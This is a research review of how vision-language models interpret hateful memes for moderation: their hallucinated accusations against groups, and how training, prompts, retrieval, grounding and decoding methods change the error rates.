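In the invented example of the bus stop meme, the model mistakes an umbrella for a rifle and makes a false accusation about men in turbans. If no automatic check catches the accusation, a reviewer reads it and has a few seconds to decide whether to remove the meme. The experiments with tweets suggest that the accusation could influence the decision, but the one with Snapchat moderators gives some hope that a professional would look at the picture and leave the meme up.

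An interpretation can also make a hateful meme seem milder. In *HateBuffer* (2025), 80 people moderated hateful comments, and those who saw versions softened by a language model rated the hate as less severe. A reviewer who reads the Pride march interpretation, with its advice about mental health stigma, might similarly underrate the insult. This evidence is indirect because the softened text replaced the offensive wording, whereas an interpretation leaves the meme in view.

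If the reviewer removes the bus stop meme, the platform has to give the user a reason. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on using language models to write these statements. If the platform reuses the model's interpretation, it accuses the user of a prejudice that the meme doesn't contain. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) argues that such systematic errors can damage users' trust in the long term, especially among creators from marginalized groups. However, even a false reason gives the user something specific to contest, because they can point out that the man is holding an umbrella.

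Calabrese and colleagues note that the moderators who review reported posts also handle appeals. If the appeal reviewer sees the same interpretation as the first reviewer, the second opinion is less independent than it looks. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of wrongly judging the meme hateful. If they judge independently, both will be wrong 9% of the time. If the same interpretation misleads them both, the figure could be as high as 30%, and the appeal would correct none of the first reviewer's errors. The experiments with moderators and crowdworkers described here tested only first judgments, so they don't show how strong this effect would be. Hiding the interpretation from the appeal reviewer until they have made an initial decision would be a simple precaution.

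The meme may eventually be labelled "hateful" in a training set. There is good evidence that a model's suggestions affect such labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they did make them feel more confident and moved their labels towards the model's.

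A developer might then ask a model to write a justification for each label. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) does this with memes that human experts have labelled. Its prompt requires the model to argue strictly for the given label and not to express doubt. This can produce useful training material when the label is correct, but for the bus stop meme it would produce a confident explanation of a prejudice that isn't there, and the next model would learn from it.

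The platform might not notice, because the same labels could also distort its tests. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that models' F1 scores for some labels were as much as 0.56 higher when measured against labels people had assigned with the help of suggestions than against labels from people working alone.

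## Is zero-shot use the cause, and does training help?

Hee and Lee called inaccurate interpretations an "inherent" problem of zero-shot use. This could mean only that an untrained model will always get some memes wrong, which few people would dispute, or it could mean that the lack of training causes the errors, so a trained model would mostly avoid them. A platform would want to know whether the second claim is true before spending money on training. The ideal test would count the same model's false statements about the same memes before and after training. Nobody seems to have run that exact test, but several studies come close.

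### Trained models that named the wrong group

Hee and Lee published evidence against the stronger claim two years before IntMeme. In *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, Hee, Chong and Lee (2023) introduced HatReD, the dataset of human-written reasons, and trained six models on it. Four native English speakers wrote 3,304 reasons for 3,228 hateful memes. Each reason followed a fixed pattern, such as a verb, the group under attack and what the meme implies about that group. The models learned from 2,982 of the memes and then explained the other 246.

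The models are now only of historical interest. Three processed pictures, and the other three processed only text, so separate software gave them a caption, the names of things associated with the picture online, and a guess at the race and gender of anyone in it. People rated the models' reasons from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the best model of each kind, including a second test on 50 memes from MAMI, which the models had not been trained on.

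| Source of the reasons | Memes | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | HatReD | 4.94 | 4.35 |
| T5, text only | HatReD | 4.63 | 3.11 |
| VisualBERT-RoBERTa, text and picture | HatReD | 4.34 | 2.93 |
| T5, text only | MAMI | 4.54 | 1.85 |
| VisualBERT-RoBERTa, text and picture | MAMI | 3.99 | 2.04 |

One HatReD meme shows an elderly white man with text about the face of terrorism in the US. According to the human-written reason, it ridicules white people as terrorists. T5's output was that the meme "vilifies the muslim by suggesting that they are terrorists", and VisualBERT-RoBERTa's output gave immigrants as the target.

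The caption given to T5 for this meme was just "portrait of a senior man". When the researchers added the word "white", T5 correctly named white people. The missing detail therefore contributed to the error, but it can't explain why T5 named Muslims. T5 must have learned to associate Muslims with terrorism, either from its original training text or from HatReD, where religious groups are the most common targets. Hee and Lee later worried that zero-shot models would reinforce stereotypes, and here a model trained on human-written reasons did something very similar.

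Training may even have encouraged this kind of mistake. All the memes in HatReD are hateful and every reason names a target, so a model trained on it learns to always name a group. Hee and colleagues intended their models for memes that a platform had already flagged as hateful, and urged caution about using the dataset to train detectors.

Another limit of training is that the models did worse on unfamiliar jokes in the MAMI test. About 26% of HatReD's memes about women express anti-feminist or patriarchal messages, and the models often explained MAMI memes of that kind correctly. But T5 claimed that a meme about American women mocked transgender women, which neither the words nor the picture suggested. This fits Hee and Lee's argument that examples can bias a model towards similar memes.

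So training does not eliminate hallucinations. HatReD can't tell us whether it makes them rarer, because the study had no untrained models for comparison.

### How much depends on the prompt?

Poor instructions might cause some zero-shot errors, and a better prompt could fix those without training. *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five open models from 2023 and four sets of memes. Its eight prompts differed in whether they included a definition of the labels, the meme's overlaid text, and a request for a short explanation.

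The table shows the results for two versions of LLaVA-1.5. The scores are macro-F1 for harmful and harmless memes, out of 100.

| Added to the basic prompt | 13B, label only | 13B, label and explanation | 7B, label only | 7B, label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.5 | 55.9 | 35.3 | 42.0 |
| Definition | 57.9 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| Overlaid text | 53.7 | 59.3 | 41.0 | 39.8 |
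| Definition and overlaid text | 62.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 60.5 |

The prompt made a large difference, especially for the smaller model. With the basic prompt, the smaller model gave every meme in the Hateful Memes sample the same label. But no single prompt was best for both models. When the prompt included the definition and the overlaid text, asking for an explanation raised the smaller model's score by about 4 points and lowered the larger model's by 12.

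Other studies also disagree about what helps. Yamagishi (2024), in *YYama @ Multimodal Hate Speech Event Detection 2024*, found that simpler zero-shot prompts worked better than detailed ones. When Mei and colleagues asked the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B to explain a meme before labelling it, its F1 rose from 59.8 to 65.9 on Hateful Memes but fell from 65.2 to 59.4 on PrideMM, a set of memes about LGBTQ+ topics. A platform would have to retest its prompt whenever the model or the kind of meme changed.

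Rizwan and colleagues examined 799 memes that LLaVA-1.5 13B still mislabelled with its best prompt. They covered one part of each meme at a time with a white patch and asked the model to label it again. If the label changed, the covered part had probably influenced the original answer.

Many false positives on Hateful Memes had two stacked pictures, one of a person and one of an ape or goat. Covering one part often corrected the label. The model may have misclassified the pairing as an insulting comparison. Many of the hateful memes it missed combined a picture of a cheerful woman with words such as "sandwich maker". Neither the picture nor the text is hateful alone, and covering parts of the meme didn't help.

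The researchers also decided that many of the apparent false alarms were correct and the dataset's labels wrong, particularly where no patch changed the model's answer. They may be right about individual memes, but the fact that an answer didn't change isn't evidence that it was correct. They scored only the labels, so the study doesn't show whether better prompts produced more truthful explanations.

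### Do a few examples help?

The easiest alternative to zero-shot use is to put worked examples in the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues compared their zero-shot prompt with one that contained three labelled memes and justifications, using 500 test memes, half of them hateful.

| Model | Hateful memes caught, zero-shot (%) | Hateful memes caught, three examples (%) | F1 on hateful memes, zero-shot | F1 on hateful memes, three examples |
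|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 38 | 39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 34 | 32 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51 | 57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o mini caught about 15 more of the 250 hateful memes when it had examples, while Qwen2-7B's results hardly changed. The examples led LLaVA-7B to miss the Holocaust meme that it had caught without them, but judging by its average, it must also have caught others that it had missed. The researchers believe that the model copied superficial features of the examples, and none of the examples had historical imagery like that meme's.

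Claude 3 Haiku's improvement looks the largest, but its zero-shot figures are inconsistent if it labelled every meme. They would be consistent if it gave no usable label for more than a quarter of the memes, perhaps because it refused to answer. In that case, the examples may have made it answer more often without making it better at understanding memes. The table could also contain a mistake.

The comparison is also flawed because the sample "non-hateful" answer in the zero-shot prompt may have made the models more likely to call memes harmless. If so, some of the benefit of the three examples may have come from offsetting that effect.

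Choosing examples carefully doesn't solve the problem either. Wang, Ren and colleagues had native speakers select one culturally representative meme for each label. These examples reduced GPT-4o mini's false alarms on Arabic memes but made it miss far more hateful ones. They seem to have made the model less likely to label memes hateful, without clearly improving its ability to tell hateful memes from non-hateful ones.

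### Teaching a model the rules first

Training could have a larger effect than examples in a prompt. Mei and colleagues, who published ExPO-HM in October 2025, argue that nobody would train human moderators by showing them memes marked only "yes" or "no". Moderators first study a manual that describes the kinds of attack and the protected groups, and ExPO-HM imitates this in three steps.

1. **Policy manual.** The researchers turned each dataset's guidelines into a short list of definitions. "Inferiority", for example, means claiming that a group is less worthy or less important. They then fine-tuned the model to choose the right type of attack or category of target from the list.
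2. **Detailed questions before simple ones.** Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and receives a numerical reward for each. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. For the first half of this step, the model answered only detailed questions about attacks and targets. In the second half, half the questions simply asked whether a meme was hateful. The model always had to write an explanation before its answer.
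3. **A reward for decisiveness.** During reinforcement learning, the model earned up to 1 point for using the right format and up to 1 for a correct answer. A smaller bonus or penalty depended on how certain the model was of its answer once it had written the explanation.

Mei and colleagues measure that certainty with conditional decision entropy. If e is the explanation, x is the meme with its prompt, and d is the final answer, then

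H(d | e, x) = −Σ P(d | e, x) × log₂ P(d | e, x)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, the entropy is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain.

Suppose the model has explained a meme and is about to answer "yes, it is hateful". The table shows the entropy for three levels of certainty and the resulting bonus or penalty under the researchers' settings.

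| Probability of "yes" | Entropy | Bonus if "yes" is correct | Bonus if "yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.20 |

The model scores highest when it is certain and correct. A wrong answer scores higher when the model is unsure, but always lower than a correct answer, because the point for correctness outweighs any bonus.

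The next table shows how each step affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Hateful Memes. The first three result columns are F1 scores out of 100. For the last, GPT-4o mini compared the model's explanations with HatReD's human-written reasons and scored the match from 0 to 10.

| Training | Hateful or not | Type of attack | Category of target | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 65.9 | 44.7 | 64.5 | 5.0 |
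| Fine-tuning on HatReD's reasons | 72.2 | 51.6 | 63.1 | 5.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 5.2 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 |
| With detailed questions first as well | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 5.8 |
| With the reward for decisiveness as well (ExPO-HM) | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 6.2 |

The most surprising result is in the second row, where training on human-written reasons improved the labels, left the explanation score unchanged, and made the model slightly worse at identifying the category of target. This is a better test than the original HatReD experiment because it compares the same model with and without training. The result suggests that imitating good explanations doesn't teach a model to understand new memes.

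The full method raised the explanation score only from 5.0 to 6.2. A score of 5 or 6 means that an explanation captures some of the key points, and a 7 or 8 means it captures most of them. GPT-5 gave lower scores, with 3.8 for the untrained model and 5.0 for ExPO-HM. Part of the gain may come from better labels, since an explanation of why a hateful meme is harmless is unlikely to match an explanation of why it is hateful.

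Human raters judged ExPO-HM's explanations better than those from standard reinforcement learning, giving them an average helpfulness score of 2.2 rather than 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the rating instructions defined a 2 as incomplete or partly incorrect, and usable for moderation "only with major edits". Moderators therefore still could not rely on the average explanation, even from a model trained specifically for this job.

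### Does training help a model name the right group?

For the risk of stereotyping, the target category matters more than the overall label. These are the 7B model's F1 scores for each category.

| Category | Zero-shot | Standard reinforcement learning | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 29.2 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Race | 42.5 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| Sex | 15.4 | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| Nationality | 26.7 | 23.1 | 61.1 |
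| Disability | 23.5 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| No target (harmless) | 77.7 | 75.5 | 84.7 |

ExPO-HM improved on the untrained model in every category, so training can reduce mistakes about whom a meme attacks. But the trained model still made many of these mistakes, especially about race and disability. The results for nationality and disability are uncertain because the test set had only about 20 memes for each.

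The categories are also broad. If a meme attacks Jews and the model says it attacks Muslims, both answers count as "religion", and the model gets full credit. Hee and colleagues had criticized earlier datasets for such broad categories, and this was part of their case for written explanations. The reward in ExPO-HM would have penalized mPLUG-Owl for treating the Pride march meme as an attack on people with mental disorders, since that is a different category from sexual identity, but not for confusing two religions or two nationalities.

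### Is a decisive explanation a faithful one?

Conditional decision entropy measures how strongly an explanation determines the answer, but not whether the explanation is true. In the bus stop example, an explanation that mentions a rifle and a prejudice against men in turbans leads firmly to "hateful", and one that mentions an umbrella and the weather leads just as firmly to "harmless", so both could have an entropy of 0.08.

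During training, the correct label protects somewhat against false explanations, because the rifle explanation would lead to a wrong answer and lose points. The label offers no protection when a false explanation leads to the right answer. If a meme is hateful, the model can invent the reason and still earn the full bonus.

Mei and colleagues found that lower entropy went with higher explanation scores across 60 results from different models and training methods (r = −0.78), and they offer this as evidence that entropy reflects the quality of reasoning. But a better training method could improve both measures without one causing the other. The correlation also compares whole models, not individual explanations, so a moderator can't use it to tell whether a particular explanation is true.

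The human raters also found that ExPO-HM's answer followed from its explanation every time, compared with 96% of the time for standard reinforcement learning. This only tests whether the answer is consistent with the explanation, so the rifle explanation would pass.

Some of the examples the paper presents as successes have doubtful explanations. One hateful meme shows dogs with the words "a group of men". ExPO-HM labelled it correctly, but its explanation cited "speciesism", or prejudice against animals, as one reason. Another meme shows someone covered in soap suds, with a joke about putting too much soap in the dishwasher. According to ExPO-HM's explanation, the word "dishwasher" reduces a person to a machine. Similar memes in the dataset usually insult women by reducing them to housework, which the explanation didn't mention.

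The model's certainty is of limited use as a warning. Its average entropy was lower when it was right (0.019) than when it was wrong (0.048), but even 0.048 corresponds to a certainty of about 99%. With standard reinforcement learning, entropy was higher for right answers (0.278) than for wrong ones (0.226). Training reduced the average gap between the 7B model's confidence and its accuracy from 30 percentage points to 16, which is still large for a moderator who has to decide which explanations to check.

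### Learning the background before the label

*Learn Before You Judge*, which Xu and colleagues published in September 2026, gives stronger evidence that training improves explanations. They noticed that teaching a model to explain and label at the same time could make the labels worse, so they separated the two tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 75.6% accuracy on Hateful Memes after training on labels alone, but 72.0% after training on explanations and labels together.

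First, GPT-4o received each training meme with its correct label and target. It searched Wikipedia for background and wrote what the text and picture conveyed, separately and together. The smaller model learned to produce this background from the meme. It then trained on yes-or-no labels, and finally on the memes it classified with the least confidence, learning to prefer the correct label to the wrong one. It had no access to Wikipedia in the test and relied on what it had learned in training.

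Three master's students with experience of labelling hateful memes rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Untrained model | After background training | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 2.35 | 3.74 | 3.94 |
| Readability | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.79 |
| Soundness | 2.14 | 3.51 | 3.67 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.39 | 3.82 | 4.06 |

Soundness is the closest of these to faithfulness, since it measures whether an explanation is logical and agrees with both the meme and the human-written reason. It rose by about 1.5 points, mostly because of the background training. The small model and the memes were the same each time, so much of the weakness in the zero-shot explanations evidently came from a lack of training.

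However, the trained model's explanations scored higher for persuasiveness than for soundness, and this gap was slightly wider than before training, so its remaining errors may be harder to notice. The untrained model's explanations were already easy to read, so fluency was not a good sign of quality.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o had the correct label when it wrote the background material, so it could work backwards to a plausible story. To check the material, Xu and colleagues asked judges to compare 100 samples with explanations that GPT-4o had written without the searches. The judges usually preferred the samples, but that doesn't establish that either text is true.

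Both trained systems failed on some of the same kinds of meme, including at least one identical meme. That meme pairs a person's photograph with the words "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet" to mock people with intellectual disabilities. Xu and colleagues' model and ExPO-HM both labelled it harmless, and ExPO-HM explained it as a joke about liking the letter P. Neither the meme nor ordinary wordplay supports that explanation, so ExPO-HM hallucinated despite extensive training.

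### How much of the problem belongs to zero-shot use?

For a small open model, between a quarter and a half of the shortfall in quality seems to come from using it zero-shot. In the soundness ratings, the untrained model scored 2.86 points below the maximum of 5, and training cut that gap by a little over half, to 1.33. In the ExPO-HM study, training cut the gap between the explanation score and a perfect 10 by about a quarter. The range is only a rough estimate, because the studies used different scales and neither scale measures how many statements are false.

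That result probably can't be applied to the strongest current models. Every model on MemeBench was tested zero-shot, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro gave complete explanations about 18 times as often as a small Qwen model. Choosing a better model may therefore help as much as training a weak one. A strong model has less room to improve, and nobody seems to have measured how much training on memes would help it.

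"Inherent" is therefore too strong if it means that zero-shot use is the main cause of wrong interpretations. Training reduces the problem without removing it, and can add biases of its own, as it did in the HatReD models. These studies don't establish how often a model invents a prejudice in a harmless meme, which is the most important question for stereotyping. Comparing explanations with HatReD's reasons can't answer it, because the dataset contains only hateful memes. ExPO-HM's better F1 score for harmless memes suggests fewer false accusations, but someone would have to read the explanations to find out whether the remaining accusations demean a group.

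## Do outside knowledge and automatic checks reduce the errors?

A platform can also try to reduce errors without training the model, by giving it facts it lacks or by checking its answers. Neither approach is sure to prevent stereotyping. In the bus stop example, a closer look at the picture could reveal that the supposed rifle is an umbrella. But the accusation about men in turbans is an inference, so a method that corrects objects may leave it in place.

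### How KAR looks things up

Wang and colleagues built a retrieval system called KAR (Knowledge-Aware Retrieval) to test whether outside facts would fill the gaps they had found with MemeBench. A web search for "man in old Chinese hat holding an Oscar" is unlikely to find the story of Zhuge Liang at Zhou Yu's funeral, so they designed KAR to identify a meme's characters before searching for its background.

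1. **Collect clues.** The vision-language model copies the overlaid text, describes the picture in a short phrase, guesses at names and states its confidence in each guess. It also suggests some web searches.
2. **Match the clues to known names.** KAR compares them with CultureBase, a database of about 5,000 characters and other cultural entities. The researchers collected the entries from Moegirl, a Chinese encyclopedia of anime, comics and games, and from the English-language site Know Your Meme.
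3. **Search the web.** KAR turns each match into a query made up of the name, the work it comes from and the words "meme origin". It combines these with the model's own suggestions and runs at most five searches.
4. **Explain the meme.** The model receives the original image again, together with the search results, and writes its explanation.

The matching step relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If r is a clue, g(r) is its embedding and u is the embedding of a database entry, the entry's score is

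score = max over all clues r of g(r) · u

The dot stands for a standard measure of how similar two lists are. KAR keeps the five highest-scoring entries, provided they score at least 0.5. It leaves out names the model guessed with low confidence.

Because the formula takes the maximum, KAR can find the right subject from one good clue. The words on the Oscar meme mention Zhuge Liang, so KAR can find him even if the model doesn't recognize the picture. In the paper's example, the model identified the character and the funeral story, and its explanation passed all four parts of the test. But a bad clue can also determine what KAR retrieves, so if a model is fairly confident about the wrong cricketer, KAR may retrieve facts that are accurate but describe the wrong person.

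### How the net gain arises

Wang and colleagues compared KAR with the standard prompt, a prompt that asked for more explicit reasoning, and a web search without CultureBase. The table shows the percentage of explanations that succeeded.

| Model | Standard prompt | Reasoning prompt | Web search | KAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 47.8 |
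| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.5 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 19.7 |

KAR raised success by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The reasoning prompt did not consistently raise it, and Qwen did worse with that prompt. The standard prompt already told the models to analyze the image "step-by-step" and listed four steps, so this result doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

With KAR, the share of explanations with all the required background rose by 4.1 to 5.0 points, and the share with all the right names by 2.1 to 6.4. However, with both kinds of retrieval and all four models, fewer explanations covered all the important visible details. With KAR, the loss ranged from 0.2 points for Kimi K2.5 to 9.0 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Wang and colleagues suspect that the retrieved text displaces what the model would otherwise have written about the picture. Their visual score measures omissions,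 so the drop doesn't mean that the models invented more objects. But the omissions leave a moderator with fewer details to check against the meme.

KAR also made many explanations worse, despite the overall gain. It corrected 26.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed explanations but turned 11.5% of its successful ones into failures. Out of 1,000 memes, Gemini would explain 603 successfully with the standard prompt and fail on 397. The table applies the published rates to these counts, with the net change calculated before rounding.

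| Added to the standard setup | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Net change | Successes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompt | 65 | 63 | +1 | 604 |
| Web search | 86 | 83 | +3 | 606 |
| KAR | 105 | 69 | +36 | 639 |

KAR therefore changes the outcome for about 174 memes, for a net gain of 36. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the researchers let models such as Gemini choose tokens partly at random and collected only one explanation per meme in each setting. Even the reasoning prompt, which supplied no new facts, changed the outcome for 128 memes. A second run with the standard prompt would have shown how many outcomes change when the method stays the same.

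Retrieval carries a different risk for weaker models, which is that it can turn successes into failures. Per 1,000 memes, Qwen3-VL-235B would gain 52 successes with KAR, more than Gemini would, but it would lose 26 of the 145 it started with. KAR improved the overall success rate of all 26 models in the study. But the share of failures it fixed was larger than the share of successes it broke for only seven models, the same seven that explained the jokes best without help.

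None of this shows whether KAR prevents stereotyping, since MemeBench doesn't penalize invented accusations. KAR could help when a model blames the wrong person or group because it doesn't recognize a reference, but the bus stop meme has no famous character to look up.

### How much can the right background fix?

Dipto and colleagues tested the effect of giving models background knowledge directly, so that they don't have to search for it. For each meme in MemeCULT-1K, a person wrote a note of two or three sentences about its cultural background. The models then explained each meme once without the note and once with it.

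The notes raised the nine models' average score from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human ratings of a smaller sample rose by a similar amount, from about 2.75 to 3.54. Adding a note also corrected the explanation that had described a cartoon about a bunched-up sleeve as a joke about sweat.

The researchers also checked which of the faulty explanations became correct. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three languages combined. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which closely match whole numbers of errors.

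| Type of error | Errors without the note | Resolved with the note | Share resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity misidentification | 92 | 25 | 27 |
| Cultural knowledge gap | 53 | 13 | 25 |
| Linguistic failure | 43 | 9 | 21 |
| Partial explanation of the humour | 33 | 14 | 42 |
| Literal interpretation | 23 | 6 | 26 |
| Hallucination | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Visual grounding failure | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| All | 267 | 74 | 28 |

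Nearly three-quarters of the errors remained even though someone who understood the meme had written the note. Dipto and colleagues say linguistic failures are especially hard to fix because a short note can't convey wordplay that depends on sound or script. But the notes resolved only a slightly larger share of the knowledge gaps than of the linguistic failures, though they should have been best at fixing knowledge gaps. Some notes may have been too short to include the missing fact.

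The results also varied by language. The notes resolved 52% of Gemini's misidentifications in Bengali but only 12% in Hindi. For the small open model Gemma 3 12B, they resolved 9 to 22% of the knowledge gaps and 20 to 36% of the hallucinations, depending on the language. Many of these percentages are calculated from only a few errors.

This experiment shows how much knowledge could help a model, but a deployed system would probably gain less. The people who wrote the notes already understood the jokes, and some notes nearly give the answer. One says that a meme is about two named cricketers "making similar cricketing mistakes", which is most of the explanation, so a model can do well on that meme by rephrasing the note.

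The automatic scores suggest that some models did this. On English memes with notes, the tiny model Qwen3-VL-2B scored 67.7 for similarity to the human explanations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.2. But people rated Qwen's explanations much lower than Gemini's, at 3.24 out of 5 compared with 4.10.

A deployed system also has to find the right background information, and may find something false or irrelevant instead. MemeCULT-1K doesn't include misleading notes, so it can't show whether a model would notice that a note contradicts the picture.

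### When a search brings back a stereotype

In *MemeTrace*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 100 real memes, including political ones and some from the message board 4chan. Their system looks for the meme in a database of 21,305 entries from Know Your Meme. If that isn't enough, it runs a reverse image search, which finds web pages containing the same or a similar picture, and then ordinary web searches. After each step, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether the evidence is sufficient and consistent. If it isn't, the system searches again, up to a set limit. GPT-4o then writes a report on the meme's meaning, origin, spread and possible risks.

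Three experts from the research team rated the reports without knowing which system produced them. Correctness averaged 4.84 out of 5 for MemeTrace and 4.21 for GPT-4o without search. Scores were closer for the section flagging risks such as hateful content or disinformation, at 4.67 and 4.40. The raters may have been able to guess the source, because MemeTrace's reports contained far more dates and names. The team also had two outside annotators repeat the ratings.

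MemeTrace's reports used 0.64 hedging words, such as "maybe" and "likely", per 100 words, compared with 1.42 without search. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence has replaced speculation. But if a retrieved page is wrong, the reader gets the error with less warning.

They acknowledge that low-quality websites or text planted by an attacker could contaminate the results. Their system ranks websites partly by how useful earlier pages from the same site were, which they say reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A useful page can also be prejudiced. A forum thread that explains a racist joke in detail may be the best available source on its meaning and also endorse the joke.

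Retrieval could make the bus stop error worse. If the model mistakes the umbrella for a rifle and describes "a man in a turban with a rifle", a search based on that description will probably return pages about armed extremists, which would seem to support the false accusation. A reverse image search avoids this problem because it starts from the picture, but it may find pages where other people used the same photograph in a hateful meme.

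Even accurate information can lead a model to misread a meme. Suppose an encyclopedia entry records that some people use a certain cartoon animal to mock immigrants. The entry would help a moderator understand those memes, but a model that retrieves it for a harmless joke with the same animal might attribute the prejudice to that joke too. CultureBase stores how people typically use each character, so it could contain entries like this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some memes in MemeBench carry stereotypes from the communities they come from. Neither they nor Shao and colleagues measured whether retrieval added stereotypes to the explanations.

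Xu and colleagues used Wikipedia, which is probably a safer source than a forum. But their searches started from the correct label and target. If a moderation system instead assumed a target before searching, it would tend to find material about that target.

A system can also retrieve warnings instead of facts. The method in *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) analyzes earlier memes to work out how a model is likely to misjudge similar ones, then adds the relevant warnings to the prompt for a new meme. One warning could be that the name of a religion is not by itself a sign of hatred. This could directly address a stereotyped inference if the model is likely to make the same kind of mistake on the earlier memes. The researchers tested how well the method detects harmful content, using 6,626 memes, which is a different task from writing accurate interpretations.

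### Tying the caption to the picture

Grounding connects the words of a caption to objects in particular parts of an image. *TRACE* (Koushik, Treharne and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help a vision-language model caption memes. One program lists the objects in a meme, and another draws a box around each. The model receives the list and the positions of the boxes, then writes captions about how the picture and text interact. A small neural network scores the captions, and the system uses the highest-scoring one to help label the meme.

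TRACE labelled 80.7% of the memes in the Hateful Memes test set correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote some of TRACE's captions, labelled 74.1% correctly zero-shot. The difference doesn't show how much grounding helps, because TRACE also trains its classifier on thousands of labelled memes. Koushik and colleagues write that grounding "notably reduces hallucinations" in smaller models, but they support this with individual examples and don't count hallucinations.

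The paper's examples show the method's limits. For a meme with the words "things I love to hunt", grounding helped a small model, InternVL-2.5 8B, recognize what was in the picture, but the model still missed the racial stereotype that the text implied. The larger Gemini model recognized the stereotype. In another meme, the object detector didn't reliably find some small guns, and TRACE wrongly labelled the meme harmless. An object detector could correct the mistake about the rifle in the bus stop example, but it can also miss a small object that the meaning depends on.

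The caption scorer may create its own risk because Koushik and colleagues train it to give hateful captions high scores when the meme is hateful, which selects for relevance to hate rather than truth. A caption that invents a vivid prejudice could outscore one that describes a hateful meme accurately but blandly. Training on harmless memes is meant to lower scores, which should offer some protection against false accusations.

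*MemHateCaptioning* (Sood, Anaissi and colleagues, 2025) uses BLIP, an older vision-language model, to answer questions about the race, religion, nationality and disabilities of the people shown, and about any animals. The system adds names from a Google image service, then passes everything to T5, the text-only model from the HatReD study, which writes the explanation.

In one example, a meme dehumanizes Russians as pigs, according to the human-written reason. T5 alone generated the explanation that the meme suggests Russians are slaves, whereas T5 with the extra details correctly mentioned pigs. Sood and colleagues say that their method reduces hallucinations, but their main results only measure similarity to the human-written reasons, and the gains are small. BLEU, which measures shared wording, rose from 0.190 to 0.212, while a measure of similar meaning fell slightly.

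The questions could also lead to stereotyping. A photograph rarely shows someone's religion or nationality, so BLIP's answer may be a guess based on clothing or skin colour. T5 then receives that guess as a fact about the meme. Asking "What is this person's religion?" about the man at the bus stop could introduce a religious group into a joke about the weather.

### Can a different way of choosing words help?

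Some methods leave the prompt alone and change how the model selects each token. Contrastive decoding, the best known, tries to weaken the language prior, or what the model expects from words alone. It runs the model once with the real picture and once with a distorted version, such as one covered in noise. Words that score well even with the distorted picture presumably come from the prior, so the method lowers their scores:

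new score = (1 + α) × score with real picture − α × score with distorted picture

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "rifle" scores 2.0 with the real picture and 2.5 with the distorted one, while "umbrella" scores 1.8 and 0.5. The model would normally choose "rifle". With α = 1, "rifle" drops to 1.5 and "umbrella" rises to 3.1, so the model would correctly choose "umbrella".

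Researchers have proposed many versions of this idea. In one, described in the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), an image generator draws a new picture from the model's caption. If the caption wrongly mentions a rifle, the new picture will contain one, and comparing it with the original can expose the mistake.

Recent tests suggest that the most widely used versions don't work as intended. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the improvements on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects, had little to do with reducing hallucination. The methods mostly shifted the model's responses toward one answer or made it choose the most probable token more often.

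Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the picture, so lower is better.

| How the model chose tokens | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
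| Contrastive decoding, noisy picture | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrastive decoding, least useful parts of the picture | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Most probable token every time | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Choosing the most probable token worked best for all three models. The correction from contrastive decoding raised the scores of hallucinated object names more often than it lowered them. When the researchers replaced LLaVA's noisy-picture correction with random numbers of similar size, the share of captions naming an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 57.2% to 51.4%.

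A platform can therefore get most of the benefit by turning off random selection, which also makes the output repeatable. But this isn't enough to prevent bad interpretations. Hee and Lee set their models to choose the most probable token, and mPLUG-Owl still misread the Pride march meme.
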